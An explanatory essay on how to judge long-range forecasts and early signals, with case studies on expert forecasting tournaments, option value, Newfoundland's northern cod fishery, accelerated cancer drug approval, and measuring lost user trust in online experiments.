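Suppose the government asks a panel of its biologists whether the cod are more likely than not to recover by 2050, and 30 per cent say yes. Those who say yes expect 35 per cent of the panel to agree with them, and those who say no expect 20 per cent to say yes. The average prediction is (0.3 × 35) + (0.7 × 20), or 24.5 per cent, so "yes" is more common than predicted and earns the better score, even though most of the panel said no.

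Each biologist does best by answering honestly because she treats her own opinion as a clue to what others think. One who leans towards yes expects 35 per cent of the panel to agree with her. She expects the average prediction to be lower, at about 25 per cent, because she thinks most of the panel will say no and underestimate the yes side. She therefore expects "yes" to be more common than predicted, which makes it her best answer. Likewise, a biologist who leans towards no expects 80 per cent to say no and the average prediction to be 77 per cent, so "no" is her best answer. The full method also rewards accurate predictions. The argument assumes a large group who started with the same beliefs and have since seen different evidence.

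Prelec says the method removes "all bias in favor of consensus", since even people who think they are in a minority should tell the truth. But an honest answer can still be wrong. If many of the biologists had read the same mistaken article, and few realised how many others had read it, their wrong answers would score well.

Prelec, John McCoy and Sebastian Seung later tested whether the surprisingly popular answer tends to be correct. According to MIT News, choosing it produced 21.3 per cent fewer errors than majority vote on questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin diagnoses and art prices. Some respondents probably knew those answers or had good evidence for them, and the method helped to find those people. There may be nobody like that for a question about 2050. Overcoming Bias' *Surprising Popularity* describes it as a big advantage that the organisers never need to learn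 the truth, but without learning it they can't discover that the method has failed.

### Do good short-term forecasters do well over 25 years?

The remaining option is to score people on questions that resolve soon and trust the best scorers' forecasts for 2050. This uses real outcomes, but it assumes that people who forecast well over short periods also do so over long ones. Testing that assumption requires old long-range forecasts, and Coefficient Giving, a funder that reviewed such forecasts, notes that many are too vague to score.

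*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examines forecasts that were precise enough to score. In 1988 and 1997, specialists and well-educated generalists estimated how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also answered questions about changes to national borders. The researchers chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave the forecasters a fair chance of predicting them.

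On nuclear weapons, the specialists were more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.034 compared with 0.057 for everyone else. When specialists gave a country more than a 50 per cent chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the others. On borders, specialists did no better than generalists (0.097 and 0.092), and errors grew with the length of the forecast about two and a half times as fast as they did on nuclear weapons.

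Tetlock and colleagues suggest that accuracy decays more slowly for forecasters who do well early on. This is encouraging for the use of short-term scores, but the early and late scores overlapped. Pakistan's nuclear tests in 1998, for example, counted towards the 5-, 10- and 25-year scores of everyone who made a forecast in 1997. The study was also small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only three countries changed their nuclear status.

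One different event could have reversed the result. The specialists thought nuclear war was less likely than the others did. No nuclear war occurred, so the specialists had the better average score on that question, 0.01 against 0.06. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if one had occurred before 2007, the specialists would have had the worse score, 0.85 against 0.73.

Short-term scores are especially uninformative about rare disasters. If a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, its chance is about 4.9 per cent over five years and 22 per cent over 25. In about 95 of 100 five-year tests, a forecaster who says it can't happen will outscore one who correctly says 4.9 per cent. Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for such questions, which gives a penalty of −ln(p) when an event happens that the forecaster gave probability p. If the disaster happens, a forecaster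 who said 1 per cent instead of 10 per cent gets a penalty of 0.98 instead of 0.81 under the Brier score, and 4.6 instead of 2.3 under the logarithmic score. The heavier penalty discourages careless dismissal, but it can be applied only after the disaster happens.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast threats to humanity by dates ranging from a few years ahead to 2100. Its report, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, covers the 38 questions out of 172 whose answers are now known.

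Both groups underestimated progress in AI. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7 per cent probability, and experts 24.6 per cent, to the results that AI systems achieved on four tests. They had given probabilities of 2.3 and 8.6 per cent to a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. But both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts were more optimistic in both areas, so they were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

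Individual forecasters easily beat members of the public, but they didn't beat a formula that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits such formulas. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose views about the distant future to trust. It found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the risks by 2100. Tetlock and colleagues had a similar result. Their nuclear specialists and generalists gave almost the same chance of nuclear war within 100 years, 40 and 42 per cent respectively. Listening only to the more accurate forecasters would not change the long-term estimate much in either case. Short-term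 skill may still help over long periods, but nobody can yet score the long-term answers. The tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030.

### What does an early miss say about later forecasts?

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, reviewed 18 months of AI predictions (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He found that superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem.

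Todd includes his own forecasts that were wrong. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The score was already 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and reached 94 per cent by September 2026.

Not all forecasters erred in the same direction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in their own scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75 per cent. In a survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, which was almost exactly right. The survey's forecasts covered a shorter period than many of those Todd reviewed, and that period ended before the large gains of 2026.

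Several wrong forecasts of AI test scores are also weaker evidence against a forecaster than they seem. The scores all depend on how fast AI improves in general, so someone who misjudged that pace would get most of them wrong, and four wrong forecasts may be closer to one mistake than to four. For the same reason, 18 months of fast progress isn't enough to distinguish people who understood AI from people who are always optimistic about technology.

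A miss is most worrying when the forecaster made a mistake about a rate and hasn't corrected it. Suppose she expects a quantity to double every two years and it actually doubles every year. Her forecast will be too low by a factor of 2 after two years, and by a factor of 32 after ten. Todd attributes his own errors partly to a mistake of this kind. He had often set his forecasts halfway between an older, slower trend and a newer, faster one, and the faster one continued. He says he had corrected this by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved. The original miss is therefore a poor reason to distrust his current forecasts.

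A forecaster can also be wrong about one step and right about the next. Todd and most other forecasters underestimated how capable AI systems would be, but they correctly expected AI to have had no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

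## How should an early signal be used when a choice cannot be undone?

A government that has closed a cod fishing ground has to decide each year whether to reopen it, and can't wait until 2050 to find out which of its biologists was right. If it reopens the ground too late, the fleet loses a few seasons' catch, but if it reopens too early, there may be little to catch for decades. A forecast that the cod will probably recover isn't enough to decide, because the government also needs to know how much damage a mistake would do and whether it could repair that damage.

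### Option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows what it will be worth if left alone. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. They showed that when people can expect to learn more, an irreversible step has to be better than waiting, which is a stricter test than being better than doing nothing.

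The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses the example of clearing a forest for farmland. The value of the crops is fairly certain, but the forest may contain valuable genetic information. The owner can put off clearing the forest until next year, but she can't undo it once it's done. *Option value* is what she gains by keeping the choice open until she knows more. Environmental economists usually call this quasi-option value, because "option value" already had another meaning in their field.

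Suppose that, given an early signal, a project has a 70 per cent chance of gaining 10 and a 30 per cent chance of losing 15. Its backers can start now or wait until they know whether it will gain or lose, but waiting would reduce the gain by a fifth.

| | If the project is good (70%) | If it is bad (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now, with no way back | 10 | −15 | 2.5 |
| Wait, then act only if it is good | 8 | 0 | 5.6 |
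| Act now, and undo a bad result | 10 | −4 | 5.8 |

Acting now is worth 2.5, so it beats doing nothing, but waiting is worth 5.6. Waiting reduces the gain by 2 in the good case, or 1.4 on average, and avoids an average loss of 4.5. If the backers had the same signal but could undo a bad result for a total loss of 4, the average loss would be only 1.2, less than the 1.4 they would lose by waiting, so they should start at once.

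In general, let p be the chance of success, G the gain, L the loss and c the share of the gain that delay costs. Acting now beats waiting if

p × c × G > (1 − p) × L

For the irreversible project, p must therefore be above about 88 per cent. If the project only had to beat doing nothing, p would need to be above 60 per cent. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, derives a rule of the same form for land, which is that the immediate benefit of building must exceed the expected loss in the cases where the owner would later want to reverse the decision.

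Waiting is worth less if it brings only another imperfect signal. If the later evidence is right 80 per cent of the time, whether the project is good or bad, waiting is worth about 3.6. If it is right less than about 69 per cent of the time, the backers do better to act now. If they will never learn anything more, they have no reason to wait, as the OECD also points out.

Under Arrow and Fisher's result, building on land now is right if the immediate benefits are large enough, even though it is permanent. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, defend the result against a critic who had confused the value of keeping a choice open, which is never negative, with the net value of preserving the land, which can be negative.

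The original result covers all-or-nothing choices. For choices about how much to commit, later theorists found conditions under which the prospect of learning seemed to justify a larger first step. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that the genuine exceptions are special cases and probably unimportant in practice, though two of the three had been defending the theory for years. In a laboratory study by Rauchs and Willinger (1996), *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, participants who expected more information before a later choice kept more options open, so people do seem to follow the theory in that setting.

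Few researchers have measured option value in real decisions, so how much it matters there is less clear. In a study of Costa Rican forests described by the OECD, Bulte and colleagues found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but that ordinary questions about the forests' value mattered considerably more.

### When only acting provides the evidence

Sometimes people learn nothing by waiting. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of an oil company that doesn't know whether there is enough oil under the sea off California. It has to drill some wells to find out, which strengthens the case for drilling some now.

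Suppose the backers of the project with a 70 per cent chance of success can run a pilot at a tenth of the full size, which reveals whether the whole project is good. If it is good, they gain 1 from the pilot and 7.2 from completing the rest late. If it is bad, they lose 1.5. The average is 5.29. If only the pilot could provide the evidence, it would be by far the best choice, because the alternatives would be acting fully now, which averages 2.5, or never acting. If the evidence would arrive anyway, waiting for it would be slightly better than running the pilot, with an average of 5.6.

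Fisher and Hanemann think that evidence about environmental harm usually comes from research, which can be done without developing the land. They add that when development does provide the evidence, the right amount of development depends on how much is needed to learn anything. The pilot is attractive here only because a tenth of the project was assumed to reveal everything about the rest.

### The collapse of Newfoundland's northern cod

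The cod off Newfoundland and Labrador once supported one of the largest fisheries in the world. According to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026), catches peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, fell through the 1970s and recovered briefly in the 1980s. The stock then collapsed, and the government imposed a moratorium in 1992.

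Fisheries scientists had been using the commercial fleet's catch rate (the catch for a given amount of fishing) as one proxy for the number of cod. Boats should catch less when there are fewer fish, but the catch rate stayed high while the stock shrank, and even rose for a time.

Research vessels, which sampled the whole area and not just the best fishing spots, got different results. In *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* (1996), Jeffrey Hutchings grouped their tows by the weight of the catch. Between 1981 and 1992, the share of tows that caught less than 100 kilograms rose from 76 to 97 per cent, while the share that caught between 100 and 500 kilograms fell from 22 to 2 per cent. Tows of more than 500 kilograms stayed at about 1.5 per cent until 1992, and then disappeared.

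Hutchings explains this by supposing that the cod formed a small, constant number of dense groups, with fewer cod in the water around them. When boats took fish from a group, others moved in from the surrounding water, so the groups stayed dense while the sea between them emptied of cod.

Suppose, using invented averages, that the small, medium and large tows caught 50, 300 and 1,000 kilograms. The average research tow would have fallen from about 119 kilograms in 1981 to about 70 in 1992. A captain who knew where the dense groups were would have caught 1,000 kilograms a tow in both years, because his catch rate measured the density of cod where he fished, which had not changed.

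A shrinking stock is also easier to destroy when the fish gather together. A fleet that takes 200,000 tonnes from a stock of a million tonnes removes a fifth of it. If the fleet can catch that amount just as easily when only 400,000 tonnes remain, it removes half. Catch rates have been misleading for other fish stocks too. Cod in the Gulf of Maine later crowded onto one small bank to feed, and the boats that followed them also reported better catch rates.

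However, catch rates may not have been the main reason for the disaster. *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse* (2005) warns that some lessons drawn from northern cod have never been checked against the data, and sets out to test this one. In *Lessons for Stock Assessment from the Northern Cod Collapse*, Walters and Maguire (1996) write that optimistic assessments led officials to set catch limits too high, and that optimistic long-term forecasts encouraged people to build more fishing capacity than the stock could support.

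Scientists also disagree about what killed the fish. Hutchings concludes that excessive fishing was the only significant cause. Fisheries and Oceans Canada now attributes the wider ecosystem's collapse to extreme cold as well as overfishing. Using a model, it estimates that natural deaths among older cod rose around 1992 to 1994 to a rate that would kill about 92 per cent of them in a year. An earlier analysis had also pointed to natural deaths, but Myers and Cadigan (1994), in *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse*, note that the analysis assumed the survey's errors were independent. If a survey overcounts cod of every age in one year, many of them will seem to have died by the next.

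Whatever the cause, closing the fishery did not quickly undo the damage. The spawning stock reached its lowest point in 1995, three years into the moratorium. Fishing has killed less than 5 per cent of the older cod each year since 2004, and the government did not lift the moratorium until 2024.

### The fishery in 2026

In June 2026 the government raised the commercial quota from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) attributes the increase to the stock being in the "healthy zone" for the first time since the moratorium. The department's assessment estimates the spawning stock at 542,000 tonnes (95 per cent confidence interval 423,000 to 696,000) and the chance that it is in the healthy zone at 70 per cent.

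The zones depend on an estimate of how large the spawning stock would be if the fishery were taking its greatest sustainable catch. Below 40 per cent of that size the stock is in the critical zone, and above 80 per cent it is in the healthy zone. The department has repeatedly lowered this estimate. The lower estimate may be correct, since the sea may now be able to feed fewer cod, but the department acknowledges that the revisions have tended to improve the stock's status by more than its growth can justify. The government reopened the commercial fishery after one such revision moved the stock out of the critical zone, although the spawning stock had been fairly stable since 2016.

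The spawning stock grew in 2025, so the new quota isn't based on the benchmark alone. The department also projected the effects of different catches.

| Total catch per year (tonnes) | Chance of a smaller stock in 2029 than in 2026 | Chance of being in the critical zone in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 1% |
| 42,867 (the 2025–26 limit) | 36% | 3% |
| 64,301 | 44% | 5% |
| 85,734 | 53% | 8% |

A critical statement on ilrtoday.ca puts the total catch under the new rules, including foreign fleets and the recreational fishery, at more than 65,000 tonnes, which is close to the figure in the third row. Oceans North (2026), a conservation group, also objected to the increase, which came a month after the government opened the recreational fishery seven days a week.

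A rough calculation shows how option value affects the choice of quota. Going from the second row to the third adds about 64,000 tonnes of catch over three years and 2 percentage points to the chance of ending up in the critical zone. If entering that zone led to another 30-year closure, with 42,867 tonnes of catch lost each year, the added risk would mean losing about 26,000 tonnes on average. Most of the fish left in the sea can be caught later; if they were lost to the fleet, the larger catch would look worthwhile. At the natural death rate of 2025, about 23 per cent of older cod die in a year, so postponing the extra catch by a year would lose only about 15,000 tonnes, and less if the survivors grow. That is smaller than the average loss from the added risk, so on these figures waiting is better.

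The calculation leaves out jobs and prices, and it treats the projections as correct. The projections are based on capelin, the small fish that cod eat, staying at the average level of 2024 to 2026, which included some of the best years since capelin collapsed in 1991. The department also left recent tagging data out of its model because the data conflicted with the surveys and catches, and it doesn't yet know why they conflict.

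### Cancer drugs approved on early evidence

A fleet that waits a year can still catch most of the cod it left in the sea, but a patient with advanced cancer may die while waiting for a drug. In 1992 the US drug regulator, the FDA, introduced *accelerated approval* for drugs that treat serious diseases. The FDA can approve such a drug if it improves a surrogate, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, though many of these surrogates are only weakly linked to survival. The manufacturer then has to run a confirmatory trial.

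Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, 2025) estimated what patients gained by not waiting for full approval. They studied 90 *indications* (uses of a drug against a particular cancer) that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. For each, they estimated how many older Americans on Medicare began treatment before the FDA gave full approval or the drug was withdrawn for that use. They applied the survival results from clinical trials to those patients.

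About 178,708 patients received a drug early, and 45.3 per cent of them received one shown to improve survival for their cancer. The patients gained an estimated 76,164 years of life by the end of 2022, an average of about five months each. The average is misleading because three approvals accounted for 68.4 per cent of the gain, while 41 of the 90 indications added nothing and four shortened lives. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or $263,371 for each year of life gained. The cost per year gained was about $26,000 for melanoma and $4.5 million for breast cancer.

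If the FDA had made everyone wait for full approval, the patients who gained those years would have lost them permanently. In the formula for acting now, c is close to 1 for someone who is likely to die before the confirmatory trial ends. Waiting has almost no value for her, so the drug only has to be better than her other options. But the FDA also decides for patients who will fall ill later and can benefit from the trial's findings. Patients disagree about whether to wait. Naci and colleagues cite a survey experiment in which many wanted certainty that a drug would lengthen their lives, and some would wait longer for that certainty.

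The total of 76,164 years could be too low or too high. Naci and colleagues stopped counting in 2022, so they missed later gains, and they assumed no gain where there were no survival data. But they also counted survival differences that could have been due to chance, and left out some of the harm from side effects. An industry-funded study estimated a gain of 263,000 years for the United States as a whole. That figure presumably also covers younger patients, but it is less reliable because the study left out 47 per cent of the eligible indications and used some evidence from outside randomised trials.

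Early approval can also cause irreversible harm. Zettler (2025), in *Assessment of Objective Response Rate by Investigator vs. Blinded Independent Central Review*, describes olaparib, a drug for ovarian cancer in women with an inherited BRCA mutation. The FDA approved it in December 2014 because it had shrunk tumours in a trial of 137 patients. All of them took the drug, so the trial couldn't show whether they would live longer than on other treatment. A later trial randomly assigned 266 patients to olaparib or chemotherapy and found that olaparib had a negative effect on survival. The manufacturer then withdrew it for that use. Zettler notes that a drug's toxicity can cancel out the benefit of a smaller tumour, either by killing patients or by forcing them to interrupt treatment.

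### A higher bar of proof

One response to cases like olaparib is to require stronger early evidence before taking a step that can't be reversed. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* that the FDA consider limiting accelerated approval to drugs that already show at least an intermediate benefit on a scale developed by European cancer specialists.

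In their own data, 62 of the 101 indications that later won full approval and that the scale could rate had started with a low rating. Confirmatory trials showed a high benefit for 46, so at least seven of those must have started with a low rating or none, and perhaps many more did. A higher bar would have delayed those drugs along with the useless ones. Raising the bar makes most sense where delay does little harm and the possible loss is large, as with the cod. Where waiting means losing nearly everything, it mostly replaces one irreversible harm with another.

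### Staged commitment

A decision-maker can also take a small step first and a larger one only if the results are good. Canada has partly done this with cod fishing. It authorised a total catch of 21,317 tonnes in 2024–25 and 42,867 tonnes in 2025–26 before setting the latest commercial quota.

Small steps limit the damage from a mistake, but they don't always provide much evidence. In 2025 fishing killed only about 4 per cent of older cod, so the stock's growth that year is weak evidence of how it would withstand heavy fishing. The government learns mostly from surveys and from research on capelin, and it could do both at a lower quota.

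Each step can also make it harder to go back. A quota is easy to cut on paper, but owners who have bought boats and processing plants because of it will lose money if it falls. The OECD cites fishing fleets as a standard example of an investment that people can't recover, and Walters and Maguire describe overcapacity that arose from optimistic forecasts. Staged commitment works best if people wait for the results of one stage before building for the next.

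Naci and colleagues suggest that Medicare pay less for a drug until it has shown a clinical benefit. This would save money and give manufacturers a reason to finish their trials. It wouldn't protect the patients who take the drug in the meantime, and a low enough price might stop some companies from bringing drugs to market early.

### Confirmatory evidence with a deadline

Accelerated approval is meant to be provisional, but it can last for years. Tibau and colleagues found that indications took a median of 3.1 years to reach full approval and 3.8 years to be withdrawn. The delay does the most harm with drugs that don't prolong survival, and in the breast cancer indications that Naci and colleagues studied, those drugs stayed in provisional use for 36 months on average, compared with 16 months for drugs that did. Three of the six indications prolonged survival, but most patients were treated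 under the other three.

Starting the confirmatory trial earlier might shorten this period. Full approval took a median of 2.8 years when a trial was already under way at accelerated approval, and 5.6 years when it wasn't. Companies may start trials sooner for drugs they expect to succeed, which may explain some of that gap. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to require that trials be under way before approval. In 2024 the FDA refused to approve odronextamab, a lymphoma drug, because the confirmatory parts of its trials had not begun to enrol patients. Naci and colleagues calculate that limiting provisional use to 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial, would have reduced the cost of each year of life gained to about $179,000.

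Researchers facing a deadline may choose outcomes they can measure in time. In Naci and colleagues' study, 26 of the 51 indications that won full approval relied on surrogates again, without evidence that patients lived longer. Survival is also harder to study once a drug is on sale, because patients in the comparison group may switch to it. A deadline also achieves little if officials are slow to act on a failed trial, as the FDA has sometimes been.

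Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *2026-27 2J3KL Northern cod fishery management approach* covers a single year, so the government has to set a new cod quota for 2027–28. This gives it a regular chance to correct mistakes, if it can detect them. With a confidence interval as wide as this year's, the stock could shrink by a tenth before the next assessment without anyone being able to tell.

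## Can trust be measured before it is lost?

The fleet's catch rate off Newfoundland stayed high while the cod were disappearing. A company's sales can likewise stay high while it uses up its customers' trust, which may take years to rebuild. To prevent this, managers need a measure that changes before customers leave.

*Trust* here means relying on somebody's future conduct without a guarantee. The philosopher Onora O'Neill says in her Reith Lectures that people need trust because they have to rely on others to act as they say they will (O'Neill, 2002, *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*). Someone who has proof doesn't need trust. For example, a chemist who has just analysed a pill doesn't need to trust the manufacturer the way a patient who swallows it does.

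*Trustworthiness* is a fact about the other party, namely whether they will act as they say. O'Neill's later lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* gives examples of trust without trustworthiness and the reverse. Investors, many of them professionals, trusted Bernard Madoff with billions of dollars while he was running a fraud. Some parents refused the MMR vaccine, although measles was the greater danger to their children. Careful people can make such mistakes too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes trust that rests on good evidence from trust in someone who is trustworthy. An investor could have had plausible evidence for trusting Madoff and still have lost everything.

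O'Neill complains that pollsters study trust and ignore trustworthiness. In a 2007 British poll, 90 per cent of people said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18 per cent said they trusted journalists to do so. The poll doesn't show which doctors or journalists deserve that trust. To judge that, people need evidence of honesty, competence and reliability, which is harder to collect because untrustworthy people have to hide what they do.

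### Surveys, behaviour and continued use

Polls may not be a good measure of trust. O'Neill points out that she might trust her doctor with a sore throat but not with a heart attack, and that she has to average the two to answer a pollster's question. She thinks actions are usually better evidence. People who say they distrust the water company mostly keep drinking tap water, although they could boil it or buy bottled water. But she adds that where people have no choice, their behaviour is poor evidence of trust or mistrust.

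Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues (2000), in *Measuring Trust*, compared what people said with what they did with real money. They surveyed 258 Harvard undergraduates, and three or four weeks later 196 of them played a game in pairs. After the partners met and separated, one of them received $15 and could send any part of it to the other. The experimenters doubled the amount sent, and the recipient decided how much to give back. The amount sent measures trust, because the recipient didn't have to return any of it, and the share returned measures trustworthiness.

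Surveys usually measure trust by asking whether "most people can be trusted" or whether you can't be too careful. In an experiment, students who said most people can be trusted sent a partner only 22 cents more than other students did, with a standard error of $1.02, so the true difference could be zero or as much as about $2. But an index of three such questions had a correlation of 0.34 with how much money students gave back when they were the ones receiving it. The questions seemed to measure people's trustworthiness better than their trust in others, perhaps because people judge others by themselves.

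More specific questions predicted the amount sent better. Glaeser and colleagues asked the students how often they lent money or possessions to friends and left their door unlocked, and the answers correlated at 0.22 with the amount sent. Students who disagreed that "you can't trust strangers anymore" sent $2.21 more than those who agreed. The questions about strangers predicted the amount sent only when the partner was a stranger, as they should.

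Different behavioural measures didn't agree closely either. In another task, each student put a price on an envelope addressed to her and containing $10, which an experimenter would drop in a public place. A student who expects passers-by to post it should set a higher price. These prices correlated at only 0.16 with the amounts sent in the game. Trusting a classmate one has just met may have little to do with trusting passers-by in Harvard Square.

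In the game, 71 per cent of senders passed on the full $15, which left little variation to explain. Ernst Fehr and colleagues (2003) found the opposite pattern in a large sample of German households, where survey answers were related to how much people sent but not to how much they returned. So it is unclear what the general question measures. The case for asking about a particular kind of reliance is stronger, because the answer at least refers to something the person might do.

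Online platforms have had similar trouble with broad questions. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes a workshop with experts from seven large platforms and several research institutions. Participants agreed that most changes to what users see have too little effect on overall satisfaction for an experiment to detect reliably. An internal Facebook document describes the company's measures of sentiment as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". Answers to questions about particular experiences, such as whether someone has seen nudity or been bullied, shift more often in response to such changes.

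Continued use is easy to count, but people keep using things out of habit or because switching is a nuisance, not only because they trust them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a Meta document about a setting that hides the number of likes on posts. When users had to turn the setting on, 0.72 per cent did, but 35 per cent kept it when it was already on. Both groups had the same choice, so most of the gap reflects inertia. A customer who has stayed with her bank for ten years may trust it, or she may just want to avoid moving her direct debits.

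### Why a short test misses the loss

Suppose a news site starts using clickbait headlines. For a given level of trust, readers click 10 per cent more often, but the headlines disappoint them, and trust falls by 1 per cent a week. If trust and weekly clicks both start at 1, then

clicks in week n = 1.1 × 0.99^(n − 1)

| Week | Trust at start of week | Clicks that week, compared with no clickbait | Total clicks so far, compared with no clickbait |
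|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | +10.0% | +10.0% |
| 2 | 99.0% | +8.9% | +9.5% |
| 10 | 91.4% | +0.5% | +5.2% |
| 11 | 90.4% | −0.5% | +4.7% |
| 20 | 82.6% | −9.1% | +0.2% |
| 21 | 81.8% | −10.0% | −0.3% |
| 52 | 59.9% | −34.1% | −13.9% |

In a two-week test, the headlines get about 9.5 per cent more clicks, so the site adopts them. Weekly clicks fall below their original level in the eleventh week. In the twenty-first, the running total falls below what it would have been with honest headlines. By the end of the year, the site gets about a third fewer clicks a week than it would have with honest headlines.

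The gain in the test shrinks from 10 per cent in the first week to 8.9 per cent in the second, which hints at a loss of trust. But if each week's figure has a standard error of 0.5 points, the difference has a standard error of about 0.7, so a drop of 1.1 points could easily be chance. Even a clear decline would be ambiguous, because an effect can also fade as novelty wears off. The effect of Pinterest's badges faded this way but stayed positive.

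Testing the reverse change wouldn't help much. After a year of clickbait, a two-week test of honest headlines would show almost 9 per cent fewer clicks, even if trust stopped falling immediately. The editors would then have evidence for clickbait from both tests.

The result depends on trust continuing to fall. If trust levelled off after falling by less than about 9 per cent, clicks would stay above their original level indefinitely, and the clickbait would be worthwhile. So the site needs to know how far trust will fall, but its click count reflects both the loss of trust and the immediate appeal of the headlines.

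### Experiments in which the sign changed

Facebook kept a random group of users on a version of its feed with fewer quality filters. The filters that made the most difference targeted clickbait and pages that exist mainly to show adverts. According to Cunningham and colleagues, who cite an internal document from 2019, this group was more active by most measures after a month, with about 0.4 per cent more impressions (items shown to users). After two years, it was less active than other users. The two-year result comes from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz, and Cunningham and colleagues don't say how large the difference was.

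YouTube made the opposite change when it demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or "tabloid-style". Watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a group without the change. The figures come from Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineer, whom John Doerr quotes in a 2017 management book.

Facebook also tried sending people only the notifications it judged relevant to them. Sigerson and colleagues report that time spent on Facebook fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group. A team with a target for this month's activity would probably have cancelled the change.

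Microsoft went further and made its search engine worse on purpose. The experiment lasted 47 days in early 2011 and involved 2.2 million users, half of whom got results from an older, weaker ranking system (Song, Shi and Fu, *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, 2013). In one example, a search for "yahoo email" returned Yahoo's home page first, followed by a how-to article and an encyclopedia entry.

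On the first day, people with the worse results made 3.66 different searches per session, compared with 3.57 in the control group, because they had to rephrase their searches to find what they wanted. A company that counted searches would have recorded this as an improvement. Sessions per user also rose for three days and then declined. The early rise may have been chance, because the difference became statistically significant only after almost two weeks, when it was negative.

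Users who got worse results were active on 4.500 days on average, compared with 4.515 in the control group, and Song and colleagues found no sign that more of them had given up the search engine altogether. Many saw little difference, since the top three results for most searches stayed the same. But the share of searches that led to a click and a stay of more than 30 seconds fell as soon as the results got worse, so Microsoft could have learned within days that it was serving people badly, well before they came back less often.

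Sigerson and colleagues stress that reversals like these are uncommon, and they do not imply that raising early engagement always reduces later use. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram replaced some users' usual feed, which was based largely on predicted engagement, with one sorted mainly by time. Over the next three months, time spent fell by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram.

None of these experiments measured trust directly. The Facebook users with fewer filters may have stopped believing headlines or may just have got bored. The result is the same for the company, but the two causes might need different remedies.

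### How Google measured learned ad blindness

People who click on adverts trust them to lead somewhere useful. If the adverts often don't, people learn to ignore them, which researchers call *ad blindness*. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) summarise how they measured this in their work on search advertising at Google. Their method separates the effect of what people have learned from the immediate effect of the adverts in front of them.

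In the simplest version, the researchers show one random group more adverts than another for several weeks, then show both groups the same adverts. Apart from chance, any remaining difference in how often people click must come from what they learned during those weeks. On the news site, the editors could run clickbait for one group for eight weeks and then give everybody honest headlines. In the eighth week, the readers seeing clickbait would still click 2.5 per cent more than the others. Once everybody saw honest headlines, they would click about 7.7 per cent less, a drop equal to the trust they had lost.

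This version gives an answer only after the treatment has ended, when people may start to unlearn what they learned. Hohnhold and colleagues therefore also used a daily comparison. One group sees the extra adverts every day. The researchers also draw a new random group each day from a separate pool of users and show them the extra adverts for that day only. Both groups get the same treatment that day, but only the permanent group has had time to learn from it, so the difference between them shows the learning as it happens.

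According to Sigerson and colleagues, the learned effect rose steeply at first and then levelled off, roughly along an exponential curve. A company can fit such a curve to a few months of data and estimate where the effect will level off. In Google's experiments on mobile phones, though, the effect was still growing after many weeks. The method also depends on recognising the same person over time. Google used browser cookies, and anyone who deletes their cookies looks like a new user, so the estimates probably understate the learning.

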